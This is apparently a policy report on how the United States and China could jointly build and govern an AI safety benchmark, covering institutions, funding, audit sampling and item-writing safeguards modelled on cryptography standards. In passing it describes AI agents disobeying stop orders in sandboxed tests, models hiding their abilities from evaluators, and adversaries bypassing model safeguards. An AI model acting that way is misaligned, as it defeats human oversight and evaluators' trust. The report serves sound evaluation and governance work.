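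However, even if the test items are harmless, the scores would still show how useful each model is for an attack. Asia Society lists cybersecurity among the risks that talks could begin with, but calls it particularly sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. It reports that American officials used export-control rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 because they feared that adversaries could bypass the model's safeguards. Under that ban, a Chinese operator would have had little chance of testing the model.

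Loss of human control seems the best subject for a first serious benchmark. The evaluator can give a model a job in a sealed computer environment, order it to stop, and count how often it obeys. Writing such a test requires no knowledge of weapons or real networks. A scenario that provokes disobedience could help someone misuse the model, but it also shows developers what to fix. The parties should at first leave out tests of whether a model can carry out AI research by itself, since these would reveal a major strategic advantage.

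Bad behaviour may be rare, which makes it hard to detect. If a model disobeys once in 200 runs on average, a test of 100 runs will miss it about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 runs without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to the situations tested, and a model that hides its abilities, as TC260 describes, would make it even less reliable.

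Performance in different languages is the easiest subject to test together and probably the least urgent for the two powers. A government choosing a model for its hospitals may want to know whether the model's medical advice is as good in Hindi as in English, and judging that takes a competent Hindi speaker. Bucknall and colleagues consider global cooperation especially useful here because no country has all the necessary linguistic and cultural expertise. The subject becomes much harder when test items touch on politics. CAISI has counted repeating Chinese Communist Party narratives as a fault, while TC260 counts content that breaches Chinese law as one. Questions about medicine or arithmetic would avoid that argument and let the two sides practise working together. But they might never move on to anything that matters, and a sign of this would be that no government ever changed a decision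 because of the results.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes shared benchmarks for AI that supports military decisions. Its *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance* calls for internationally accepted tests of whether models that advise on foreign policy tend to recommend escalation. It also suggests benchmarks to confirm that AI in early-warning systems performs as expected and has safeguards against an accidental nuclear launch. Experts from several countries would write the tests, and lawyers would help check compliance with the laws of war.

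The United States and China do have a common interest. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which Asia Society calls the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries so far. But CSIS concedes that states may hide systems that perform badly, or decline to take part to avoid disclosing what they have. China is also unlikely to join benchmarks that CSIS presents as a way for the United States to lead in setting norms, in line with an American plan to counter Chinese influence on standards.

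Evaluators could repeatedly give released models a crisis between invented countries and count how often each model recommends force. This would not reveal any state's military doctrine, and it might help officials avoid models that give reckless advice. The results would be much less informative about the systems that armed forces actually use, which may run on other models and secret data, and would not show whether an early-warning system can interpret its sensor data.

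### Why the American cyber benchmark can't be the shared one

The United States already has an official process for deciding which models have dangerous hacking skills. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

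Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order rules out a mandatory licence for new models, but developers cannot choose whether a model is labelled as covered. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), objected that the NSA applies the label through a benchmark that developers cannot see or contest.

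The order doesn't define the threshold, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July. The agencies met their August 1 deadline. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the voluntary framework, but the White House would not disclose its contents, and both the benchmarks and the thresholds are classified. The White House does not appear to have amended the order since.

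Secrecy is useful here because it prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok (2026) accepts in a critical article, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. A developer who knew the threshold could also aim to stay just below it.

The same secrecy makes the threshold useless between rivals. If the NSA declared a Chinese model dangerous and a similar American one safe, China couldn't tell whether both had faced the same test. The US couldn't prove it had been fair without revealing the test items and the threshold, which would defeat the purpose of classifying them.

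Even a list of verdicts without scores would reveal roughly where the threshold is. Suppose Beijing learned that the NSA had labelled GPT-5.5, but not Opus 4.6, a covered model. CAISI's public scores on hacking challenges were 71% for GPT-5.5 and 46% for Opus 4.6, so Beijing could guess that the threshold corresponds to a score between the two. Further verdicts would narrow the range.

The choice of assessor is another obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and apply it, with no outside body to catch errors. It proposes independent American research centres as assessors, which might reassure American companies. A Chinese developer would have a more basic objection to the NSA, whose mission includes attacking foreign networks as well as defending American ones.

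The two countries could instead agree on an open threshold for a separate test. For example, a model might need extra safeguards if it completes a certain number of steps on an invented network. Each country would keep its classified benchmark for its own decisions and privately compare the results with those from the shared test. If the NSA kept finding dangerous models that fell below the shared threshold, the threshold would be too high. American officials could ask to lower it, but they might be unable to explain why without revealing what the classified benchmark had found.

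## Choosing who governs, runs and pays for the benchmark

If Washington and Beijing agreed on an open threshold, they would still need a body to apply it. No existing body combines the trust of both governments, the skill to test the strongest models and the power to obtain them. Even within one country, skill and power over companies are hard to combine. The candidates include clubs of friendly states, a new treaty agency, a consortium funded by companies and a pairing of two national institutes. They differ in who votes, who pays, who hires the staff, whom they exclude, how skilled they are and whether companies must cooperate.

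### Testers without power, officials without testers

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China. The people who know how to test advanced models and the officials who can give orders are mostly different people.

CAISI has more testing expertise than any other part of the US government. According to Executive Gov, it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. But companies take part voluntarily, and CAISI cannot block a release. Officials elsewhere hold more power, such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the trade negotiations that produced the new AI dialogue with China. Bessent has a small staff, though, and the Treasury has done little work on AI.

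In China, several ministries share responsibility for AI, and the Cyberspace Administration (CAC) requires security assessments from companies that develop large language models. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin point out in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that many of the best Chinese experts work in research institutes with no authority to demand a company's most advanced models or its internal logs. The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks, but Asia Society considers it too weak to direct the ministries that manage the industry.

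This gap could ruin a shared benchmark if testers produce an excellent score that no official has to act on, or if diplomats promise access to models that they cannot deliver. Asia Society blames the gap for the failure of the first official AI talks between the US and China, held in Geneva in May 2024. Generalists from the White House, the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry ran the talks, and the channel did not survive the change of US administration. A new president's dislike of his predecessor's projects may explain the channel's end just as well.

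The gap is also narrower in secret work. The NSA and the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories have both technical skill and official weight, but they are the American bodies a Chinese developer would be least willing to give access to its model.

### CAISI and its missing counterpart

In late September 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, and CAISI became CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assesses American and "adversary" systems, and searches foreign models for backdoors. It also works with other NIST staff to ensure "U.S. dominance" of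 international standards, so it can represent one side in a joint test but can't referee it.

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the center's annual budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British institute's. Lee and Hedlin put it at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* shows that none of the center's six teams was hiring at the end of September, and that the center employs only US citizens, so it could not itself recruit a mixed American and Chinese team.

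CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. The White House pushed out a new director in April after four days because of a previous job at Anthropic. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the next director resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's head in charge. The centre formally answers to NIST, but two former officials told Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

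In June the administration reportedly told the centre to pause its evaluation reports, but in July the centre published findings on two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. A Chinese official could fairly ask whether the pause applied only to American models. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. About two weeks later the centre released draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment.

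The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), seemingly the most obvious partner for CAISI, is a network of existing institutions. Its founders presented it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, with support from prominent scientists such as the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. CnAISDA does not test models itself, although several of its members do. CAISI can assign a team, rent servers and approve a score, whereas CnAISDA would first have to find a member to do the work, and another member might dispute the result. CnAISDA also cannot make a Chinese company hand over a model.

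None of the individual members is an ideal partner either. Shanghai AI Lab has testing experience, but it also develops models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence develops models too, and it is on the Entity List, the US register of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, may be the closest to CAISI in form. Asia Society thinks that talks with the United States could push China to concentrate testing in a few CnAISDA members with more authority. Until then, American negotiators would need both a laboratory that can run the test and a regulator, such as the CAC, that can obtain the model.

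### Clubs with one power missing

The Network is the only candidate with government testers who have already worked together, through joint exercises and a common guide to good practice. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* dates its founding to November 2024 and reports that the United Kingdom became its coordinator at the San Diego meeting in December 2025. The members are turning what they have learned into more detailed guidance, according to UK AISI. Each government funds and staffs its own institute. Most institutes rely on companies to grant access to models voluntarily, though the European Commission can demand access to general-purpose models sold in Europe to evaluate them.

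China's absence is the Network's main weakness, and inviting China to join would not be enough to fix it. China would be one of eleven members. Six of the other ten are treaty allies of the United States, and France would be represented both on its own and through the European Union. NIST (2026) announced in February that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Any delegation advocates for its own country, but Beijing would have little reason to let this group decide disputes about a Chinese model. China could still use the group's published methods.

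The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, has a very different membership from the Network. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts 29 founding members and places them all in the Global South, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan and even Russia. The best argument for WAICO is that it gives a voice to countries that mostly import AI. Many African governments will soon have to choose between American and Chinese models, but Kenya is the only African member of the Network.

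The United States is not a founding member of WAICO, and few people in Washington would be persuaded by a Chinese-led organisation's verdict on an American model. WAICO has so far concentrated on training and norms, and has no record of testing models. Chatham House notes reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download the companies' model weights. If Beijing restricted downloads, outside testers and WAICO's members would lose their easiest way to examine Chinese models.

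### Bodies that already include both

A UN benchmark would have the broadest legitimacy, because every state has a vote in the General Assembly and none can easily exclude a rival. The United States and China would also both help pay for it, since they owe 22% and about 20% of the UN's regular budget. But the UN has few people who can test advanced AI. The scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025 assesses research and does not run tests.

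A UN body could publish results that others produce, but it would be a poor choice to produce them. Most governments could not supply the technical skill it would need. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study of 24 countries led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, found that most were fairly well prepared in their institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. The United States is also unlikely to agree to a UN body in this role. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

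The joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is less visible and probably more useful. Its formal name is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The American and Chinese national standards bodies are full members, along with roughly 40 others.

A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the full members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions don't count. If 40 full members vote and nobody else does, 27 votes in favour would meet the two-thirds requirement, but the draft needs 30 because 11 votes against would block it. Neither the United States nor China can pass or block a standard alone, though either may be able to persuade enough other members to help block one.

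The committee could standardise what a test report must contain, such as the model version, the token budget and the number of attempts. It could not run the test, because it has no laboratory and keeps no secret questions. A standard typically takes about three years, while the American models that CAISI matched with V4 and GLM-5.2 came out four months apart. Details that change with every generation of models, such as prompts, would have to go into a separate document that testers can revise quickly.

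### How states accept each other's security certificates

Even with a common standard, states need a recognition agreement to oblige them to accept a foreign laboratory's results. Computer security has had one since 1998.

In the early 1990s a company that wanted to sell a firewall to several governments could face a different security evaluation in each country. Governments in North America and Europe merged their rules into the Common Criteria, a catalogue of security requirements and methods for checking them that ISO and IEC also publish as a standard. Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States then agreed to accept one another's certificates. The agreement, now called the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, has more than 30 member states.

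The firewall's maker chooses and pays a laboratory that its government has approved. The laboratory examines the firewall and writes a report. A national certification body reviews the report and issues a certificate for that version of the firewall. The other members accept the certificate without repeating the work. Experts from other members periodically examine each certification body. Some members accept certificates without issuing any, as the United Kingdom has done since 2019.

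Members recognise certificates only up to a limit. The Common Criteria have seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which indicate how thoroughly the laboratory checked the product, not how secure it is. Members originally recognised certificates up to EAL4, but in 2014 they lowered the general limit to EAL2 and kept EAL4 only for products tested against a detailed profile that members had written together for that type of product. If a German firewall has an EAL4 certificate without such a profile, the other members have to recognise the evaluation only up to EAL2. Members made the change partly to make results easier to compare and reproduce.

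A state can also refuse to recognize a certificate on national security grounds, and it doesn't have to buy a product whose certificate it recognizes. A new member can join only if all existing members consent.

India is a member of the arrangement and issues its own certificates, but China and Russia are outside it. Both have adopted the text of the Common Criteria as a national standard, yet they and the members do not have to accept each other's certificates. An AI agreement could easily end the same way, with American and Chinese laboratories following the same ISO standard and each government trusting only the results from its own laboratories.

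The precedent still suggests a workable rule of recognising only results that another laboratory could reproduce. For AI, governments might start by accepting each other's scores for open-weight models on public questions with a fixed harness. They could add a secret test after writing its specification together. The comparison is weakest on timing, because a security certificate can remain useful for years, while a developer may change an online model without renaming it. An AI certificate would therefore have to identify the exact version and expire quickly.

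### An inspectorate for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The new agency would grow out of the Network in five phases, in which members would run their first evaluations, strengthen the Network, develop safeguards through the AI summits, monitor compliance and finally try out data centre inspections. States without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced AI chips.

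Of the candidates, only a treaty agency would combine its own staff, an income fixed by its members, and the power to oblige governments to make their companies cooperate. Belfield also argues that AI may be easier to monitor than nuclear technology. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control, whereas many steps in making advanced chips are each carried out by only one to three companies.

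The nuclear comparison is less encouraging for a test shared by the two strongest powers. The IAEA inspects civilian sites in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states only where those states have offered access, and it doesn't check their weapons. Its inspections are therefore mainly a precedent for inspecting other countries. Governments can also object to individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran excluded several of the most experienced ones.

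Belfield's incentive has a similar problem. The United States and its allies control the best chips, so China would be joining a system in which its rivals could cut off its supply, and that threat weakens as China makes more of its own chips. The same paper proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI in a joint project, which would not help the agency look neutral. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. A benchmark needs much less, since testers can measure a model's skills without inspecting the data centre where it was trained.

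### A consortium, a neutral host or a pair

MLCommons is a non-profit consortium in the United States that runs widely used speed tests for AI hardware. In 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that checks how chat models respond to dangerous requests and keeps some of its prompts secret. Member organisations pay for the work and help direct it. The founding board in 2020 included Alibaba as well as Google and Nvidia, so Chinese and American companies have already governed benchmarks together. MLCommons could probably start running a shared international benchmark sooner than any intergovernmental body.

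The companies that take its tests also help to write and fund them. This is tolerable when they are checking one another's chip speeds, but less so when they would all benefit from a lenient safety test. An American organisation must also obey American sanctions. In 2019, after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, the engineering association IEEE, based in New York, barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers. IEEE reversed the decision within days, but Chinese companies probably still remember it.

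Singapore has good relations with both powers and belongs to the Network. Its AI Verify Foundation has worked with MLCommons on a Chinese version of AILuminate, and Singapore already issues Common Criteria certificates. It could host the machines and hire a small permanent staff. But it is exposed to pressure because it depends on trade with both powers and on American chips. It also cannot compel OpenAI or DeepSeek to provide a model. If Singapore did everything itself, whichever power did worse would accuse it of giving in to the other.

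Two national institutes could also run the benchmark as a pair, for example America's CAISI and a laboratory that Beijing designates. This would need no new organisation, and neither side could outvote the other. A good precedent is ABACC, the joint inspection agency that Brazil and Argentina, once rivals with secretive nuclear programmes, have run since 1991. Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites, and the two governments split the budget equally. But the two countries had already begun to reconcile when they founded ABACC, and the IAEA checks their sites as well. An American-Chinese pair would have no third party to settle disagreements, and the rest of the world would have no say.

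The table compares the eight candidates. For those that don't yet exist, or have only just started, the entries describe the most likely arrangement.

| Candidate | Who votes | Who pays | Who hires | Who is left out | Technical skill | Must companies cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Ten members | Each member | Each institute | China | High | Mostly no |
| New treaty agency | Parties to the treaty | Parties, in fixed shares | The agency | States that don't join | None yet | Yes, if the parties pass laws |
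| UN body | All UN members | All UN members | The UN | Almost nobody | Low | No |
| WAICO | Member states | Probably China above all | Its Shanghai headquarters | The United States | Unproven | No |
| ISO/IEC committee | National standards bodies | Those bodies and buyers of standards | Each body sends experts | Few countries | High for standards, but runs no tests | No |
| MLCommons | Member organisations | Members | MLCommons | Companies under US sanctions | High | No |
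| Singapore | Singapore, unless it shares control | Singapore or its clients | Singapore | Anyone it turns away | Good, on a small scale | No |
| Pair of institutes | The two governments | Each side | Each side | Everyone else | High, but scattered in China | Voluntary in the US; China could compel |

No candidate does well on every question, so a combination is more promising. The two powers would be at the centre, because only they can bring in their own developers. The arrangement would also include a neutral host, outside auditors, and methods borrowed from the Network and ISO/IEC.

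### Who pays

Money can bias a benchmark even if nobody alters a score. In the Common Criteria system, the manufacturer picks and pays the laboratory, so a strict laboratory may lose customers to a lenient one. AI companies are about to gain the same kind of influence over their auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that leading American developers had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December.

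Lee and Hedlin would have an industry association or a government agency choose and pay the auditors instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a separate American body to accredit and fund evaluators. Both proposals would make evaluators independent of the companies they judge, but neither would satisfy a foreign rival, because an American agency could still favour American companies.

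Whoever writes the questions can also have financial ties to AI developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI and kept from developers. The partnership gave the government questions that its own staff might not have been able to write. But Meta, which develops AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. A foreign government would want to know about that stake before accepting the questions, even though it doesn't mean anyone favoured Meta.

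The two powers could pay equal amounts into a common fund for the shared benchmark two years in advance, so that neither could stop a test by withholding money when it expected a bad result. Developers could pay a fixed fee into the fund but would have no say in who tests them. The sums needn't be large by government standards, since CAISI evaluates many models on $10–15 million a year.

### Dividing the four roles

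Suppose the two powers want to know how often AI agents obey an order to stop. They agree on 300 simulated scenarios and begin with models that are already on the market. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model obeys. They divide the work like this:

- **Designers:** American, Chinese and Brazilian teams write 100 scenarios each.
- **Host:** Singapore provides the machines and stores the scenarios.
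- **Operators:** One American and one Chinese engineer carry out every run together, and both sign the record.
- **Auditor:** A Swiss team, which has no other role, checks the records.

Both powers must consent to any change in the rules. The auditor releases the scores without a vote, on a date fixed in advance and together with any objections, so a government that dislikes a result can dispute it but can't suppress it.

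American designers might pick scenarios that suit an American model. Suppose that model leads its Chinese rival by 20 points on the American scenarios, trails by 2 on the Chinese ones and leads by 1 on the Brazilian ones. The American set raises its average lead to 6.3 points. If the official result is the median instead, the lead is 1 point. However biased the American set is, the median will stay between the Chinese and Brazilian results, −2 and +1.

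An operator might instead record that a model obeyed when it did not. Raising the score by 5 points would mean falsifying 15 of the 300 results, and the engineer from the other country would have to miss or tolerate it. The auditor then compares a random sample of the scores with the saved records of what the model did. If it checks 60 of the 300, the chance that it picks none of the 15 false results is

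(240/300) × (239/299) × … × (226/286) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3%. With a sample of 30, the chance would be about 20%. This works only if the saved records are genuine, so the operators should send copies to both capitals as soon as each run ends.

Singapore could tamper with the machines, so the engineers install the software themselves from a copy that both governments have inspected. It could also leak the scenarios, and this division of roles makes a leak easier to trace but does not prevent it. The Swiss auditors could wrongly approve a result or raise a false alarm, but they could not change the scores, because both governments would already have them.

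Two parties acting together could still rig the result. If the American and Brazilian designers both favoured the same model, the median would no longer protect the other model. Washington or Beijing might also pressure Singapore and Switzerland at the same time. Adding countries would make such collusion harder, but would also let more people see the scenarios.

Either power could also withdraw or fail to get its own companies to participate. Each government should therefore appoint a tester and an official with authority over access to models. For China, the official could come from the CAC. The American choice is harder because no official can currently order a company to provide an unreleased model. The White House could make participation a condition of its voluntary accord with developers, or Congress could require it.

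## Writing test items that no party can rig

Dividing the four roles doesn't stop designers from favoring the kinds of questions that their own country's models handle well, and they can do this even if every answer in the key is correct. Rivals therefore need a way to write items that doesn't depend on each other's good intentions.

Cryptography is a close precedent. A bank or ministry that adopts an encryption standard has to trust that whoever wrote it did not hide a weakness in the mathematics. The United States won worldwide acceptance for an encryption standard in 2001, but later had to withdraw a random number generator and failed to get two more ciphers into an international standard.

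### AES: a contest among people trying to break each other's work

By the 1990s computers were becoming fast enough to guess the keys of DES, the standard American cipher. The US government first promoted Skipjack, a classified cipher in a chip that let officials recover keys with a court order. Five outside experts inspected Skipjack and found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Smid (2021), who was responsible for the next standard at NIST, recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that their review changed few minds. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the chip's key recovery scheme.

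NIST started again in January 1997 by publishing draft requirements and asking for comments before anyone had submitted a cipher. Outsiders helped settle the key sizes at a workshop. The final call required each entrant to supply a full description, source code and an analysis of known attacks. The fifteen accepted ciphers came from entrants in twelve countries (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*), but none came from China or Russia.

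The entrants had good reason to look for faults in one another's ciphers. By March 1999 cryptographers had claimed attacks on five of the fifteen, and none of those five reached the final. At the last conference, a panelist from each finalist team named the cipher they would favour apart from their own. The other four teams' panelists all chose Rijndael, a Belgian entry, on condition that it scrambled the data more times. NIST selected Rijndael in October 2000, left its design unchanged and approved it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in December 2001.

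The NSA did not enter. According to Smid, NIST had feared that an NSA victory would make the contest look like a sham. NIST also worried that the NSA might find a classified weakness in an entry, which would force NIST to reject the entry without explaining why. The two agencies found no good solution, but the situation never arose. A similar problem could easily arise in a shared AI benchmark, where a government may object to a biology question without wanting to reveal what makes it dangerous. The parties could let each government strike out a small, fixed number of items without giving reasons, and publish how many each one struck.

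NIST also refused to choose the winner by adding up points. Nechvatal and colleagues explain that people disagreed about the weights, and that a scoring system devised without much public discussion would have seemed unfair. A benchmark has to produce numbers, so its designers need to discuss the weights publicly before they see any results.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: constants from an interested party

Encryption also needs random numbers, because a key protects nothing if an attacker can predict it. In 2006 NIST published a standard with several methods for generating them. The NSA had contributed one, Dual_EC_DRBG, which uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply a point such as Q by a number s to get another point, sQ, but it cannot feasibly work out s from Q and sQ. The generator keeps s secret, outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of sQ, and uses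 the horizontal coordinate of sP as its next secret number.

Suppose that whoever chose the points made P a known multiple of Q, so that P = dQ. That person can recover sQ from the output by trying out the few missing digits, and then calculate

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

which gives away the next secret number and so all later output. Someone who doesn't know d sees two ordinary points.

The NSA supplied P and Q. Researchers pointed out the danger in 2005, while the standard was still a draft. NIST added an optional way to generate other points, but it recommended the NSA's and required them for official validation. In 2006, researchers also found that the output wasn't quite random. NIST accepted the NSA's assurance that this didn't need fixing, although discarding more of each output would have solved the problem and closed the possible back door.

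In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption and influence standards. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator. In April 2014, NIST removed it from the draft revision, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) announced the final version.

In the official review, the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten considered it highly likely that the NSA had built in a back door. He believed that NIST had acted in good faith but deferred to the NSA, partly because it had no elliptic-curve specialist at the time. NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked whether there was a back door, when they should have asked whether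 to standardise an algorithm that could have one. Felten added that NIST could easily have drawn new points at random in a public ceremony.

### Simon and Speck: designers who wouldn't explain

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices, and then proposed them for an ISO/IEC standard. In the first consultation, the United States and Russia supported the proposal while Germany and Norway objected, so countries did not split along alliance lines. Two of the ciphers' designers became editors of the draft, which put them in charge of answering objections to their own work.

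Experts from other countries asked for a design rationale explaining why the designers had made their choices and which attacks they had tried. The designers at first replied that this wasn't their job. In 2017 they released one that relied largely on analysis outsiders had already published. It listed a security margin above 25% for every variant, meaning that known attacks broke less than three-quarters of the scrambling rounds. Committee experts recalculated the margins from the document's figures and got at most 18.2% for Speck. The designers called this a misunderstanding. They refused to say whether the NSA knew of attacks that academics had not discovered.

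In the first national ballot, 15 countries approved the draft and 8 rejected it, which put approval at 65%, just short of the required two-thirds. The second ballot passed the threshold by 15 to 7, but the experts judged that substantial objections remained. The third went 14 to 8. In April 2018 the working group met in Wuhan and voted 8 to 4, with 4 abstentions, to cancel the project. It stressed that it did so because there was not enough confidence in the ciphers, and that it was not judging their quality.

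The NSA still got the ciphers standardized for a narrower use, radio tags, which a different subcommittee handles. NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* reports that ISO published both for this use in November 2018. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in 2024. Only one body should admit items to a shared benchmark, so that nobody can take an item rejected by one body to another.

AES earned trust because NIST set the criteria first, gave competitors a reason to find faults and let everyone see the evidence. Those who doubted the NSA's later proposals had to take its word at the decisive point. But AES is an imperfect model for a benchmark, because a published test question may soon be worthless, while a cipher remains useful after publication. Rivals can publish their rules, sample items and retired items, but they need some other way to check the items still in use.

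### From a written specification to a sealed bank

Suppose states A and B want to test how well models answer questions about technical documents. They first agree on a written specification of what the test will measure. It lists the subjects and the number of items in each, the languages, the permitted sources and the excluded topics. Without it, either side could later argue that the other's items measured the wrong thing.

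Each state writes 500 items, with the same number in each subject. A few resident reviewers from both states then read all 1,000 in a closed room at the host's site. They look for wrong answers, ambiguous wording and questions that require knowledge of one country's habits. The parties should judge reviewers by the faults they find, just as entrants in the AES cipher competition were rewarded for breaking ciphers. No author should rule on objections to their own items.

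School testing already has a similar process in PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. National experts reviewed the items for its 2018 reading test at several stages, and their comments guided revisions. The OECD's *Annex A6. Are PISA reading scores comparable across countries and languages?* lists final ratings from 65 national centres, including Russia's and one for four Chinese provinces and cities. On average, the centres rated 76% of the items highly relevant to preparing students for life. The OECD also sends the statistical results back to participants for comment, according to the *PISA 2022 Technical Report*.

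The governments can't check their resident reviewers' judgement without seeing some items themselves. They could **draw 100 of each state's 500 items at random**, examine them with outside specialists and then publish them as samples. The other 400 stay secret. If state A has planted 10 faulty items, the chance that the draw misses them all is

(400/500) × (399/499) × … × (391/491) ≈ 0.10,

or about 10%. With 25 faulty items it is about 0.3%. This catches only faults that a specialist can recognise by reading the item.

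Rivals can organise the random draw so that neither has to trust the other. NIST failed to do this with P and Q. Each state picks a long random number and publishes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the number changes but doesn't reveal it. Once both hashes are public, the states disclose their numbers and check them against the hashes. A public program then uses the sum of the two numbers to select the items. As long as one state chose its number at random, the other cannot steer the result. A state that dislikes the outcome could refuse to disclose its number, but everyone would see that it had refused.

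**Translation** needs its own check. Chinese has a single character, 亿, for 100 million, so a hurried translator might turn 14亿 people into 14 billion instead of 1.4 billion and make the answer key wrong. Writers should draft half of the items in each language. A second translator then translates each item back into its original language without seeing the original, and a third person compares the two. Earlier research found that reading items produced unusual results more often in Asian countries and in languages outside the Indo-European family, so the OECD has reason to be careful with translation.

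The parties then **pilot the items on open-weight models** from both countries, running them on the host's machines to keep the questions secret. If several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong. The pilot also shows which items are too easy. In the statistical model that CAISI uses, an item's information about an AI model is p(1 − p), where p is the AI model's chance of solving it. That is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.05 when p is 95%, so it takes roughly five easy items to replace one of medium difficulty. The closed models that the parties test later may be stronger than the pilot models, so the designers should keep some items that no pilot model solves, provided that specialists from both sides have solved them independently.

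The host **seals the remaining 800 items** by encrypting them and publishing a hash of the whole file, so nobody can swap an item unnoticed. Before the first official run, the parties also **fix the scoring rule**. They decide how many attempts a model gets, which forms of an answer count, whether a refusal counts as a failure and how much weight each subject gets. They also agree to drop any item that proves faulty from every model's score, so that no party can challenge only the items that hurt its own side.

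Finally, the parties **retire items on a schedule**. They might replace 100 of each state's 400 items every year and publish the old ones, so that outsiders can eventually check whether they were fair. The remaining 600 let the parties compare scores from one year to the next. PISA linked its rounds this way in 2006, when 22 of its 103 science items came from earlier rounds. A lottery should pick which items to retire, so that no government can propose dropping the ones its models fail. If the parties suspect a leak, they should retire the affected items at once.

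### Detecting items that favour one side

An item can be correct, clear and well translated and still help one country's model. The parties can look for this by comparing scores by author. The figures in this example are invented:

| | 400 items from state A | 400 items from state B | All 800 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from state A | 66% | 54% | 60% |
| Model from state B | 54% | 66% | 60% |
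| Gap | +12 points | −12 points | 0 |

The overall scores suggest two equal models, but the gap shifts by 24 points depending on who wrote the items. If the answers are independent, the standard error of that shift is

√[2 × (0.66 × 0.34 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 400] ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 points. The shift is nearly five times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation and authorship matters.

The models tied only because each state wrote the same number of items. If state A had written 600 of the 800 items and state B 200, and each model's scores on each state's items had stayed the same, A's model would have won 63% to 57%. Small item banks can also hide the problem. With 100 items from each state, the standard error is nearly 10 points, so even a 15-point shift could easily be due to chance.

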